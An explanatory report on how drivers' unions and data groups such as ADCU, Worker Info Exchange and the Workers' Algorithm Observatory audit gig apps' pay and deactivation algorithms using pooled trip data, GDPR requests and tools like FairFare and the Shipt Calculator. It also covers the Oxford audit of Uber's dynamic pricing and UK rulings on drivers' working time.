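# How app drivers' unions and data groups use audits of pay and dismissal algorithms: evidence, campaigns, court cases and laws

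## How do ride-hailing apps set pay, and who organises the drivers?

Ride-hailing apps such as Uber, Lyft and Bolt match passengers with nearby drivers, who supply their own cars and log on when they choose. Delivery apps such as Uber Eats do the same for couriers. In both trades, software does much of the work of a dispatcher or manager. It allocates jobs, sets pay, rates workers and disciplines those who fall short. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Since about 2020, drivers' unions and allied data groups have audited the software to try to find out how it treats drivers. An audit here means a systematic test of what an algorithm does, run from outside the company with the workers' own data. The unions and data groups have taken the results to courts, regulators and legislatures.

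In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court described how Uber's system worked in London, based on a tribunal's findings from 2016, when about 30,000 drivers used the app in the London area. The app sent each request to the nearest available driver, who had ten seconds to accept and usually learned the destination only when picking up the passenger. A driver who ignored the warnings and declined three trips in a row lost access to the app for ten minutes. Drivers with at least 200 trips whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5 faced deactivation, meaning that Uber closed their accounts.

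### Uber's pay systems in the UK

At first, pay was the most transparent part of the system. When the driver pressed "complete trip", the app calculated the fare from the trip's duration and distance, with a multiplier at times and places of high demand. Uber charged the passenger's card, deducted a "service fee" that was a fixed percentage of the fare, and paid the driver weekly. The driver could open a record of each trip in the app and see what the passenger had paid.

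That percentage is the take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that the company keeps. It began at 20%. In 2015 Uber raised it to 25% for new drivers only, and that November City A.M. reported that drivers at a London protest carried banners reading "Underpaid Bullied Easily Robbed". Some years later, Uber moved the longer-serving drivers to 25% too, citing equal treatment in a message to them that appears in TaxiPoint's *Long-serving Uber drivers set for 'Service Fee' increase to 25% next month*.

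A driver with the trip record could easily check how their pay was calculated. Uber has published example rates of £2.40 to start, £1.20 a mile and 12p a minute. At those rates, a hypothetical five-mile trip lasting 20 minutes would cost the passenger £10.80 (£2.40 + £6.00 + £2.40). Uber would take 25%, or £2.70, and the driver would get £8.10.

Uber changed this arrangement in three steps. First, in October 2020, it introduced upfront pricing, which set the price before the trip rather than at the end. According to Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023), the price still depended on time of day, expected distance and duration, and surge at busy times. If a trip differed greatly from the estimate, pay reverted to actual time and distance.

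Uber's second move was to stop showing drivers the passenger's fare. In December 2021 the High Court ruled that private hire operators in London must contract with passengers directly, rather than act as agents between passenger and driver. Uber applied the ruling across the UK from 14 March 2022. Passengers now paid Uber, Uber separately paid the driver, and the company removed both the fare and the service fee from drivers' trip receipts. It assured drivers that their take-home rates would stay the same. The ruling explains why Uber gave up the service fee as a contractual device, but it does not clearly explain why Uber stopped showing drivers the fare. After that date a driver could still work back from the £8.10 to a fare of £10.80 by assuming that Uber's cut had stayed at 25%, but could not check that assumption on the screen.

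Under dynamic pricing, the third change, Uber calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its take rate varies and can no longer be assumed. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, the Oxford audit of Uber's pay in the UK, date the system's arrival in London to the first quarter of 2023. They say its inputs include the pickup and drop-off points, the time, the probability that the driver or passenger will cancel, and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Worker Info Exchange, a drivers' data group that is suing Uber over the system, says in *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* that variable commission began in the UK in 2022. Both dates may be right, since Uber's guide, last updated on 28 January 2023, describes the change as already under way outside London.

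Uber says the change makes trips more attractive to drivers while keeping prices competitive. A trip with a long drive to the pickup may pay more, and a short trip in an area full of drivers may pay less. Uber told drivers that some prices would be slightly higher and some slightly lower.

Under dynamic pricing, the offer card for the same five-mile, 20-minute trip might show £8.10. Uber's take rate is 25% if the passenger paid £10.80 and 46% if the passenger paid £15, but the driver sees £8.10 either way. If the next identical trip pays £7.20, the passenger may have paid less or Uber may have kept more. Because Uber does not disclose its full formula, the driver cannot show by calculation that either payment is wrong. Binns and colleagues note that Uber also bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. In December 2024 Uber began showing drivers a weekly average take rate, which may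 reveal an overall trend but does not show how much Uber kept from any single trip.

The contracts outside London changed again in 2026, when Uber became the drivers' agent. It now charges them a service fee of between 3% and 49% of each fare, including VAT (TaxiPoint, *Uber reveals that service fees can reach up to 49%*, 2025). This range applies to individual trips and does not show the average fee. Andrew Brem, Uber's UK general manager, said that nearly every operator outside London already worked this way and that drivers would keep their holiday pay and other benefits (TaxiPoint, *Agent model brings Uber operations in line with rest of UK*). The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), a British drivers' union, objected that drivers cannot predict their earnings when the fee can jump to 49% (TaxiPoint, *DEVASTATING IMPACT*).

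### Why the data matters in a dispute

Drivers who complain that their pay has fallen usually have only their own trips as evidence. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025), a study of a tool for pooling American drivers' trip records, describes organisers working from anecdotes and screenshots, which the companies dismiss as cherry-picked. Screenshots are also hard to take, because an offer typically stays on the screen for only 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is at the wheel.

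Media reports cited by Binns and colleagues put Uber's cut of the fare, or take rate, as high as 47% on some trips in Britain. A spokesman replied that such rates were "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the take rate had been stable for many years. The reply is statistically sound, because drivers are more likely to photograph an outrageous trip than an ordinary one, and a handful of bad trips proves little about the average. But only Uber had the records needed to compute the average, so nobody outside the company could check whether it had been stable.

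In its guide to upfront pricing, Uber credited the new method with 500,000 more trips outside London, but it gave no period or baseline and did not say how many drivers shared the extra work. The number may well be correct, but drivers could not tell from it whether their hourly pay rose or fell. Samantha Dalal, one of the researchers behind FairFare, told the Mozilla Foundation that private companies dominate the public account of gig work "because only they have access to those data sets".

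Drivers therefore need records that a screenshot cannot supply, covering ordinary trips as well as bad ones, and enough drivers over a long enough time to show a trend.

### Uber v Aslam and the two definitions of working time

Drivers and Uber fought over employment status before they fought over data. Uber said drivers were independent contractors who worked for their passengers, with Uber acting as booking agent. Two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, won a test case against Uber at an employment tribunal in 2016. Uber lost three appeals, the last in a unanimous Supreme Court ruling on 19 February 2021.

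In British employment law, a "worker" falls between an employee and someone running their own business. Workers have a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday but, unlike employees, cannot claim unfair dismissal. The UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were workers because Uber fixed the fares and dictated the contract terms. Uber also penalised drivers who turned down too many requests, used ratings to control how they did the job, and kept them from forming lasting relationships with passengers. The court observed that, in practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's measures of performance.

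A second question was when a driver is working. The tribunal had ruled that drivers are working whenever they have the app on, are inside the licensed territory, and are ready and willing to accept trips. Uber argued that they are working only while carrying passengers or, failing that, only from the time they accept a trip. The two sides differ mostly over standby time, the hours a driver spends logged in and available but without a trip.

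The UK Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's decision, but on narrow grounds. Legally, time counts as working time if the worker is at the employer's disposal, and Lord Leggatt, giving the judgment, found it difficult to say this of a driver who is also waiting on a rival's app. He called it a matter of fact and degree. Waiting for Uber counted as work if Uber so dominated London that its drivers could not in practice offer themselves to anyone else, but "the same analysis would not apply" if they could. The drivers won the point because nobody had shown the tribunal in 2016 that a comparable app was operating in London.

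Uber responded in March 2021 by accepting worker status for its drivers. It promised them holiday pay, a pension and at least the minimum wage, but counted time towards that wage only from when a driver accepted a trip. Aslam told Fortune (2021) that this was a step in the right direction but five years late, and that drivers would still go unpaid while waiting for a job.

The choice of definition can decide whether a driver has a claim. Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours, spends six of them driving to pickups or carrying passengers, and makes £108 after costs. That is £18 an hour on Uber's definition, which counts only the six hours, and £10.80 on the tribunal's, which counts all ten. If the minimum wage is £12 an hour, Uber owes the driver nothing under its own definition and £12 for the day under the tribunal's. Binns and colleagues also point out that Uber has little reason to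 limit the number of drivers on standby if it does not pay them, because it can put more cars within reach of passengers at no extra cost. They describe Uber's conduct since 2021 as partial compliance with the judgment. Whether it amounts to a breach for a particular driver today depends on what that driver was doing on other apps, which is the question the Supreme Court left open.

Later tribunals have tended to favour the drivers. In *Bandi and others v Bolt* (2024), the Employment Tribunal counted waiting time as work unless the driver was "multi-apping", that is, available on several apps at once. Bolt has permission to appeal and argues, among other things, that it cannot tell when a driver is multi-apping, according to Employee Benefits. Leigh Day, the drivers' law firm, expects a hearing in October 2027 (*Bolt drivers' claim*). In a 2026 case against the London car firm Addison Lee,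 Leigh Day won a ruling for the drivers that logged-in waiting time counts as work, except where a driver stayed logged in long after finishing a shift. The dispute is not settled, so any audit of hourly pay has to report both definitions of working time or choose one.

### The organisations

Aslam and Farrar's case grew out of an existing drivers' movement. ADCU joined Britain's official list of trade unions on 13 July 2020, but its founders had been helping drivers since 2013. They won the 2016 tribunal claim as part of an earlier group, United Private Hire Drivers, and organised a national strike against Uber in 2018 (Radulovic-Viswanatha, 2020). Aslam later served as ADCU's president. The members elect working drivers and couriers to run the union as volunteers.

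Uber bargains with the GMB, a large general union, rather than with ADCU. It recognised the GMB in May 2021 as the representative of up to 70,000 drivers (GMB, 2021). Their agreement covers matters such as pensions and safety but gives the union no power to negotiate earnings, and smaller unions criticised the agreement for this in Computer Weekly's *Uber signs collective bargaining agreement with GMB*. ADCU's demands in *Organising, Supporting, and Representing App Drivers & Couriers Across the UK* still include collective bargaining agreements, along with a minimum of £2 a mile and a 15% cap on commission. Because ADCU does not bargain with Uber, it has to find leverage elsewhere, which largely explains its interest in lawsuits and data.

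American groups that organise app drivers include the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, Rideshare Drivers United in California, and Colorado Independent Drivers United, which is backed by the Communications Workers of America, a national union. The New York group is the oldest of the three. Bhairavi Desai and a group of taxi drivers founded it in 1998, before Uber existed, and it later expanded to app drivers. Federal labour law requires companies to bargain only with unions of employees, and Uber and Lyft treat their drivers as independent contractors. Drivers' groups can therefore sign up members, strike and lobby, but they cannot force either company to negotiate unless a state or city creates that right.

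Worker Info Exchange, the data group suing Uber, is a non-profit with no members to bargain for. It helps drivers in the UK and Europe obtain the data that apps hold on them, and it was already supporting ADCU's legal campaign by July 2020. James Farrar, the second claimant in the Uber case, founded and directs the group. According to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, he worked in corporate sustainability at the software company SAP before driving for Uber.

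The Workers' Algorithm Observatory at Princeton University is a research partner to drivers' organisations. It launched in 2022, with funding from the Mozilla Foundation, to help workers and their allies pool data and investigate the systems that set pay and schedules. Its researchers supply programming and statistics, including tools such as FairFare, and leave campaigning and any bargaining to the drivers' organisations.

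### The data rights

British and European drivers can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, to get access to the companies' records. The UK kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. The GDPR applies to anyone on whom an organisation holds data, whatever their employment status, so drivers could invoke it while the courts were still deciding who was a worker.

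Three of its articles matter here.

- Article 15 lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. This is a data access request. Where the organisation makes certain kinds of automated decision, the article also entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved.
- Article 20 lets people obtain a narrower set of data, broadly what they have themselves provided, in a form that a computer can read and that they can pass on to someone else.
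- Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, those that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person and involve no meaningful human involvement. The EU text allows them in limited cases, for instance where a contract makes them necessary, and then the person can usually insist that a human being look at the decision and can contest it.

Article 22 gives a driver whose account Uber has closed a way to challenge the dismissal, which is some of the protection that employment law withholds from "workers". Articles 15 and 20 are more relevant to pay, because the files drivers obtain under them may contain the trip records that the app does not show.

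Drivers first saw these rights as a way to win the argument over their employment status. In July 2020, shortly before the UK Supreme Court heard Uber's appeal, four British drivers backed by ADCU went to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, to demand their data and an explanation of the algorithms. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, said in DutchNews.nl's *UK taxi drivers take Uber to court for access to personal details* (2020) that the drivers wanted to show that Uber acts as an employer, and needed to know everything Uber knew about them to do so. Uber replied that it works hard to provide the data people are entitled to and explains why when it withholds any, for example because disclosure would infringe another person's rights.

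## How do drivers get hold of the data?

### Asking the passenger

The quickest way for a driver to find out Uber's cut of a trip is to ask the passenger what they paid. British drivers began doing this when their receipts stopped showing the fare. One told Binns and colleagues of a passenger who had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. In Colorado, passengers often raised the subject themselves. Union members there told Calacci and colleagues, for the FairFare study, that some passengers were already angry about the price when they got in, and that drivers showed them what the trip paid the driver to calm them down.

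If a passenger truthfully tells the driver what they paid, the driver can work out the take rate for that trip. A collection of such answers would probably overstate the average take rate, as screenshots of outrageous trips do. Drivers can also lose their work for asking. Uber forbids the question in Britain, and the Colorado organisers said that drivers there had lost their accounts over such conversations.

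The FairFare researchers first hoped to collect fares systematically from passengers. Each driver would display a flyer with a QR code, which passengers would scan to enter what they had paid. The driver would enter the pay for the same ride on a phone, and the researchers would match the two entries using the code's number and the time. This would have produced both figures needed to calculate a take rate, but the drivers rejected the plan. They feared that a passenger would complain about being drawn into a discussion of pay, or that the flyer would break the app's rule against advertising for third parties. Either could lead to deactivation. The researchers had not foreseen this risk, and they began looking for a way to get fares without involving passengers.

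### Screenshots and the Shipt Calculator

Most apps show workers some record of their past jobs, and workers can screenshot it without asking anyone. The hard part is turning thousands of screenshots into a table. In 2020, researchers and organisers built a tool to do this, the Shipt Calculator, for workers at Shipt, an American grocery delivery company that Target owns. Binns and colleagues credit it as a direct inspiration for their audit of Uber. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes how the calculator worked.

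Shipt's workers, called shoppers, pick goods in a store and deliver them. Until spring 2020, Shipt paid them $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value, so a $50 order earned $8.75 before any tip. The company then began testing a new system, which organisers called V2. Shipt said V2 took account of order value, mileage and shopping time, and would match pay more fairly to effort. Shoppers could not check this because the calculation was opaque, and many reported that their pay had fallen.

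Organisers working with Coworker.org, a non-profit workers' group, began collecting screenshots of shoppers' job histories. They typed each order into a spreadsheet and marked it as V2 if the pay differed from the old formula. This took many hours because many shoppers had hundreds of orders. The organisers also had no practical way to tell contributors anything about their own pay.

The researchers offered to build a website or a text-message bot. The organisers strongly preferred the bot, because many app workers do not own a desktop computer. Shoppers texted screenshots to the bot, and software extracted the date, order value, pay and tip. After ten orders, shoppers could text "PAY" to learn how many of those orders were paid under V2 and what they would have earned under the old formula. Other commands gave the average tip, a comparison with shoppers in the same city, and a download of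 the shopper's own data. The organisers edited the bot's messages, helped choose the research questions and recruited the shoppers.

By October 2020 the bot had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The software made mistakes, such as reading a $16 payment as $6. Such errors are especially harmful in this design because they can make an order paid under the old formula look like a pay cut under the new one. Calacci and Pentland therefore kept only orders in which pay and tip added up to the recorded total. They also excluded payments over $55, orders worth more than $500, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. That left 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

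Calacci and Pentland then worked out what the old formula would have paid for each order. In one case, a customer bought $187.55 of goods. The old formula gives $5 plus $14.07, or $19.07, but the shopper received $14. They counted any order whose pay did not match the old formula as V2, which gave 3,119 V2 orders and 2,152 old ones. They did not need a separate group of workers for comparison, because they compared the actual pay for each V2 order with what the old formula would have paid for it. V2 orders paid more on average than old ones ($13.58 against $12.36), but comparing those averages would have been misleading because the orders had different contents.

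V2 raised the average worker's pay by 57 cents an order. Yet 41% of the workers, or about 57 people, earned less under V2 than they would have under the old formula, and half of those lost at least 10%. Their losses continued week after week from August to October, which suggests that V2 consistently disadvantaged some kinds of work or worker. Calacci and Pentland could not identify which. Apart from pay, they knew only the workers' locations, and they found no link with the state in which people worked. They also found no pattern in the rollout, which had reached some workers by February while others were still on the old formula in mid-October.

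Among these 140 people, V2 clearly raised pay for some and cut it for others, which no single shopper could have discovered. But we can't assume that 41% of Shipt's roughly 200,000 workers had their pay cut. The sample was recruited through organisers' posts on social media and workers' forums, where people with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

The study's estimates of hourly pay are much weaker. Screenshots do not record hours, so Calacci and Pentland counted a day's work as the time between the first delivery and the last. On that basis, pay before tips fell below the state minimum wage in 35% of shifts. The hours include any breaks and work for other apps, but leave out the time spent on the day's first order. Calacci and Pentland call these figures rough approximations.

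The method also depends on a published pay formula to compare against. If an app had always kept its formula secret, a similar bot could show that pay varied but not what drivers had lost.

A more recent attempt in Delhi went less well. *Forced Volatility* (Sekharan, Kasliwal and colleagues, 2026) describes GigSaathi, a WhatsApp bot that the researchers built with the Rajdhani App Workers Union for Blinkit couriers. Blinkit delivers groceries within minutes from small neighbourhood warehouses, and the researchers wanted 10 to 12 couriers at each one to send in a screenshot of their earnings every week. Few did, despite daily reminders and eight in-person visits. Couriers left the job, changed shifts or stopped answering. The team couldn't offer useful analysis until enough data had come in, which put couriers off joining.

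The team cut the number of warehouses from five to three and began collecting records from any courier they met. This gave them 41 order records and 23 weekly records. In the 41 orders, pay rose with distance but, after accounting for distance, did not rise with the time an order took. This fits what couriers said about unpaid time spent waiting at locked gates and climbing several flights of stairs, though the sample is far too small to describe Blinkit's pay in general.

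The projects differed in how often contributors had to take part, which may explain a good deal. Almost half of the Shipt contributors sent all their orders in a single day, covering 45 days of work on average, so they had to use the bot only once, while GigSaathi's contributors had to take part every week. Apps can make a single large submission impossible by showing less history. According to Sekharan and colleagues, Blinkit shows couriers six months of past earnings, Instamart one month, and BigBasket two weeks, and none of them breaks past earnings down by order.

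### Mass data access requests

Drivers can use a data access request to get records that never appear on their screens, but only where the law gives them that right. Each driver receives many files, which few drivers could interpret. Worker Info Exchange therefore files requests for many drivers and pools the replies. The Oxford audit used replies for 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips, and Binns and colleagues describe the procedure.

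The driver signs an affidavit that lets the group request the data, receive it and use it for advocacy and research. Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. The researchers worked out what the columns meant from a guidance document that Uber supplies and from drivers' weekly earnings reports, and asked drivers and organisers whether their interpretation made sense. They then wrote a program that the group's staff could use, without technical training, to clean and join the tables. It ran on one laptop in the group's office, and only a senior member of staff had access to it.

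To calculate a take rate, the researchers needed the passenger's fare from one table and the driver's pay from another. Uber's files contain no trip identifier linking payments to trips, so they matched the two by timestamp. If the trips table shows a £15 fare for a trip that finished at 14:32, and the payments table shows £8.10 paid to the driver at the same time, the researchers treat these as one trip and get a take rate of 46%. They had a good check on the matching for the years before 2022, because the files also listed Uber's commission, which always came to the advertised 20% or 25% of the fare.

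The researchers could not link reimbursements, such as those for London's congestion charge, to particular trips, so they left these payments out of the take rate.

Before the pooled data went to the university, a second program removed names, email addresses and other sensitive details. It replaced each driver's Uber ID with a scrambled code that the driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace back, but the researchers could not. These safeguards matter because the files can hold almost ten years of a person's working life. The researchers took legal advice on whether Uber might sue over trade secrets or intellectual property, and concluded that the risk was low.

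This method requires the driver to do little more than sign and wait, and it yields more data than any other. The files cover good and bad trips, go back years, and record time spent waiting as well as driving. They can also help in a dismissal case. Calacci and Pentland report that Worker Info Exchange once contested a deactivation by comparing the location records in a driver's file with the activity on the driver's phone.

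Uber still decides how to organise the records, and it can change them. In February 2022 the "original fare" column stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and the commission entries disappeared. Binns and colleagues connect this with Uber's change of contracts that year. The true fares returned in February 2023, just as dynamic pricing reached London. The records therefore lack the twelve months that would have been the best baseline for judging how dynamic pricing affected Uber's cut.

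Uber has also argued in court that passengers' privacy may prevent it from handing over full GPS records. Calacci and Pentland point out that drivers could record the same routes on their own phones. Access requests do not reveal what a driver spent on fuel, and Uber's files do not show whether the driver was also waiting on a rival's app.

Companies have not always complied with drivers' requests for data. Calacci and colleagues write that this hampered Worker Info Exchange's attempt to pool data, and that drivers had little legal recourse when a company failed to respond. Binns and colleagues, who worked alongside the group for two years, report that getting an answer often took complaints to regulators and legal representation. Neither study counts the refusals or measures the delays, so it is hard to say how much worse this is than what other people face when they request their data.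 The 258 usable replies show that persistence can work, but the effort involved helps explain why Binns and colleagues advise other researchers not to try the method without a specialist organisation behind them.

### Payroll services and FairFare

After the drivers rejected the QR code, a FairFare researcher came across Argyle, a company that supplies proof of income and employment for app workers. A worker logs in to their Uber account through Argyle, which then copies their work history and passes it to whichever organisation the worker has approved. The records included what the passenger paid. Some American drivers could already find passenger prices on Uber's website, but only as weekly totals.

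To test Argyle's records, one researcher booked several rides with a colleague who drove for Uber. The records matched what both saw in the app. The test supports the accuracy of the records for new rides, but it cannot show whether they include every ride from earlier years. The team limited the tool to Uber because Argyle's Lyft records did not yet include what passengers paid.

FairFare runs in a web browser, so drivers have nothing to install. They can name the union or group they belong to, consent to the research, and link their Uber account. Argyle then fetches the account's full history and updates it daily. FairFare texts the driver a short survey asking what they think Uber's take rate is and what would be fair. It then shows them their actual average, highest and lowest rates. The researchers analyse the pooled data and give the union charts and reports. Organisers had asked for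 this because they wanted evidence for lawmakers without having to gather another thousand screenshots.

The tool divides Uber's fee by the passenger's price without the tip. If a passenger pays $30, of which $5 is a tip, and Uber's fee is $7.50, the take rate is 30%. The researchers leave out rides with a negative take rate, which can occur when Uber gives the passenger a discount and makes a loss. Leaving them out pushes the average up somewhat. The Oxford audit kept its loss-making trips, so the two averages are only roughly comparable.

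Sharing data through FairFare takes drivers far less effort than taking screenshots, and its use has grown as a result. The Colorado study used records from 45 drivers. By December 2025, FairFare held data on four million rides from more than a thousand accounts, according to the Princeton article *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025). Staff at a drivers' union use another tool built on Argyle, described in *FareShare* (2025), to estimate the wages that deactivated drivers have lost. The researchers began a three-month trial of the tool in December 2024, and the union kept using it afterwards.

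This convenience depends on drivers trusting Argyle, a company they may never have heard of, with access to their accounts. Organisers found that some drivers remained wary despite repeated reassurance. Calacci and colleagues identify two main dangers, which are that Argyle might resell access to the data and that Uber might find out who had taken part, perhaps through a subpoena. Argyle's terms offer some protection, as they limit sharing to partners the worker has approved and state that Argyle has no relationship with the companies whose data it collects. FairFare keeps names and account details apart from the trip records and deletes a driver's data on request.

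Uber might also cut off this access. Calacci and colleagues note that a tool that exposes only one company gives that company a reason to restrict access or to lobby for a law that makes its competitors disclose too. They plan to develop their own way of collecting the data. Binns and colleagues prefer access requests partly because the files come straight from the company, with no intermediary to filter them. American organisers would have to weigh that advantage against the speed of a tool that can collect a driver's history after a single login.

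### Apps that check and record

Some drivers and programmers have built tools that check the company's pay calculations or keep a separate record of the work. Armin Samii, a computer scientist who delivered for Uber Eats, noticed that the company had paid him for one mile when he had travelled four. Uber Eats denied by email that there was a bug, but Samii eventually reached someone by phone who admitted the error and paid him the $4 difference, he told Salon (2020). He then wrote UberCheats, an extension for the Chrome browser, to find out how many other couriers had the same problem.

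Business Insider reported that Samii's early data showed Uber paying for too short a distance on 25% to 30% of trips, and leaving out an average of two and a half miles per delivery. CCW Digital's *Programmer Makes Claims Of Systematic Flaw In Uber Eats Pay Structure* reports that he later drew on four days of submissions from around 160 couriers. Couriers who installed his extension, UberCheats, presumably already suspected a problem, so the true rate among all couriers was probably lower. But the extension's main value was in identifying individual mistakes, which a courier could take up with Uber without needing a representative sample.

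Uber got Google to remove the UberCheats extension from the Chrome store by complaining that the name infringed its trademark and that people might mistake the extension for an Uber product. Vice's *Uber Shuts Down App That Told Drivers If Uber Underpaid Them* reports that Samii called the trademark claim false.

In Brazil Uber went further and sued StopClub, an app that helps drivers work out which trips are worth taking. This time Uber lost. StopClub, which has since renamed itself GigU and expanded to the United States, says in its own publicity that it won 3–1 in a Brazilian appeals court, and the app is still available. GigU's *Driving the Gig Economy's Dignity Revolution* lists a profit calculator, a history showing which offers paid best, and automatic screenshots of each offer.

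Automatic screenshots could record offers that the other methods miss. FairFare analyses completed rides, so it cannot show what Uber offered for rides that drivers turned down. The Colorado union had wanted to study offers and bonuses, but gave up because capturing offers by hand was too laborious and risky. An app that captures them automatically removes most of that work and some of the risk. However, GigU sells its app as an aid to individual drivers, and a union would still have to persuade many of them to share their records before it could draw conclusions about pay across a city.

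Calacci has also built Gig Box, which an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022) describes as an open-source app for delivery workers, especially those who use several apps. It tracks their shifts and location, calculates pay per mile or after expenses, and lets them share the data with organisers and researchers. Because the worker's own phone records the data, the log is not limited to one company's records. That could be useful in Britain, where the right to be paid for waiting may depend on whether a driver was available on another app. However, such an app has no data from before the worker installed it, and it can record the passenger's fare only if the company displays it.

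### Comparing offers side by side

None of the methods above directly tests whether an app offers two drivers different pay for the same job, though drivers have reason to wonder. Binns and colleagues report that in February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", and spoke of targeting trips according to drivers' preferences and behaviour.

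To test whether the app offers drivers different pay for the same trip, several drivers would park together, log on at the same time and record every offer they received. They would need only their phones, but they would give up paid work during the test and have to decline offers to keep it going. If two phones showed the same trip at the same moment with different pay, the drivers would have strong evidence that pay depends on something about the driver or the account, though they still would not know what it was.

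A clean comparison may be hard to get. In 2016 Uber's app in London offered each request to one driver at a time. If it still does, the second driver sees the trip only after the first has declined or ignored it, by which time the price may have changed. The drivers would have to repeat the test many times, varying who received the offer first, to tell whether a difference in price came from the driver or from the few seconds' delay.

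Researchers can also use pooled records. Calacci and colleagues suggest adding drivers' demographic details to FairFare's data to look for unequal pay for similar work without adequate justification, which the legal scholar Veena Dubal calls algorithmic wage discrimination. Researchers would be comparing similar trips rather than identical ones, but they would have millions of them.

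## What did the audit of Uber drivers' pay in the UK find?

In June 2025 Binns and colleagues presented their audit at a computer science conference in Athens. It used records of 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers from 2016 to 2024, with at least 100,000 trips in each year. Most of the drivers worked in London.

After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in early 2023, these drivers earned less per hour than in the year before, mainly because they spent longer waiting for work. Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its share now varied widely from trip to trip and was above 25% on more than half of trips. The evidence on how Uber divides fares is much stronger than the evidence that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay.

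### What the drivers wanted to know

Over two years, two of the researchers regularly spent days at Worker Info Exchange's offices and attended union meetings and protests. A few months after dynamic pricing began, one researcher and one organiser ran a workshop for 15 drivers who wanted to learn from their own work data. They showed the drivers simple charts, described possible directions for the audit, and used the discussion to choose what the audit would measure.

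The drivers particularly wanted to see whether their pay was rising or falling, partly to decide whether to keep working for Uber. One chart showed hourly pay with and without standby time, and drivers called the line that included standby "the real line". Many doubted that Uber still took only 25%. They also thought that waits were getting longer because Uber had recruited so many new drivers (one put the number at 10,000). Some suspected that the app sent them fewer offers after they turned a trip down, so the researchers later compared drivers' acceptance rates with their pay.

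This approach let the researchers answer drivers' own questions, but it also meant that the researchers' partner had a stake in the answers. The researchers themselves wanted their work to support campaigns for worker justice. They published their code and data, so sceptics can check the calculations.

### Hourly pay

The researchers calculated hourly pay by adding up what Uber paid a driver in a week, subtracting what it charged the driver, and dividing by the hours worked. From 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour on Uber's definition of working time and £15.98 on the employment tribunal's, which also counts standby time. Both figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The difference between the two averages implies that drivers spent about 46% of their logged-in time waiting for an offer.

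Binns and colleagues then compared the year before dynamic pricing with the year after, using the Retail Prices Index (RPI) to adjust for inflation.

| Average real pay per hour, before costs | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby time counted | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Standby time not counted | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

These amounts are higher than the five-year averages, probably because those averages are not adjusted for inflation and include the pandemic, when drivers waited a long time between trips.

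Drivers earned only 3% less per hour spent on pickups and trips after the change, but they spent more of their logged-in time waiting. Dividing one row of the table by the other gives the share of logged-in time spent on pickups and trips, which fell from roughly 60% in the year before to 53% in the year after. That drop accounts for about four-fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour. The drivers at the workshop were therefore right to worry about waiting times, and any explanation of the fall in pay has to cover why the waits grew.

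According to the paper, standby time has risen by over an hour a week since 2022, while driving time has stayed roughly the same. The pay figures imply a much larger increase. A driver with 25 hours a week of pickups and trips would have waited about 17 hours at the old ratio and 22 hours at the new one. The researchers' chart shows standby time in hours per day, so "a week" may be a mistake for "a day".

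TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) adds that many drivers earn less than the minimum wage after running costs. That may be true, but the audit did not measure those costs, so the claim depends on other estimates of them.

### Uber's share of the fare

Drivers once received a fixed 80% or 75% of the fare. Under dynamic pricing, their share was often only 50% to 60% and sometimes less than half. On other trips, Uber paid the driver more than the fare and made a loss. Uber's mean share of the fare (its take rate) was still 25%, but the median was 29%.

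A small example shows how the mean can hide what happens on most trips. Suppose a company handles five trips of equal length.

| Trip | Passenger's fare | Driver's pay | Company keeps | Take rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £11 | −£1 | −10% |
| B | £10 | £7 | £3 | 30% |
| C | £20 | £14 | £6 | 30% |
| D | £20 | £13 | £7 | 35% |
| E | £30 | £18 | £12 | 40% |

The five take rates average exactly 25%, so the company can truthfully report that figure. Yet it took at least 30% on four of the five trips, and it took the most from the most expensive one. It kept £27 of the £90 that passengers paid, or 30%, compared with the £22.50 it would have kept at a flat 25%. The average of the five rates is lower than 30% because it gives the loss on a £10 trip as much weight as the gain on a £30 trip.

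The audit does not report what share of total fares Uber kept. Its 25% figure seems to be the mean of Uber's percentage cut on each trip. If so, and if Uber took a higher percentage of more expensive fares, its share of total fares was above 25%.

In their discussion, Binns and colleagues call the 29% a median "per driver", but it makes more sense as a median across trips. They found that 46% of drivers had an average take rate of 25% or less. If the median driver's rate were 29%, only about 4% of drivers could fall between 25% and 29%, and there are probably many more than that.

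#### Promotions and fees

Uber calculates the weekly take rate it shows drivers differently from the researchers, deducting passenger promotions and third-party fees from its own share. Suppose the full price of a trip is £20, Uber gives the passenger £4 off, and the driver gets £14. The researchers count £6 for Uber, a take rate of 30%, while Uber counts £2. The researchers argue that Uber chose to give the discount and that the full price shows how it values the trip. Their method is useful for comparing drivers' pay with the prices Uber sets, but Uber's method better measures what the company kept, since it never received the £4.

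Third-party fees are harder to judge, because the researchers had to leave out reimbursements such as those for London's congestion charge. If a passenger's fare includes the charge and Uber passes it on to the driver, the audit wrongly counts that money as Uber's. This could inflate the take rate on some trips, but it can't explain the trips where Uber lost money.

#### Do drivers earn less on dearer trips?

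In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025), lead author Reuben Binns said that Uber takes a bigger cut of more valuable trips, and that the driver therefore earns less per minute the more the customer pays.

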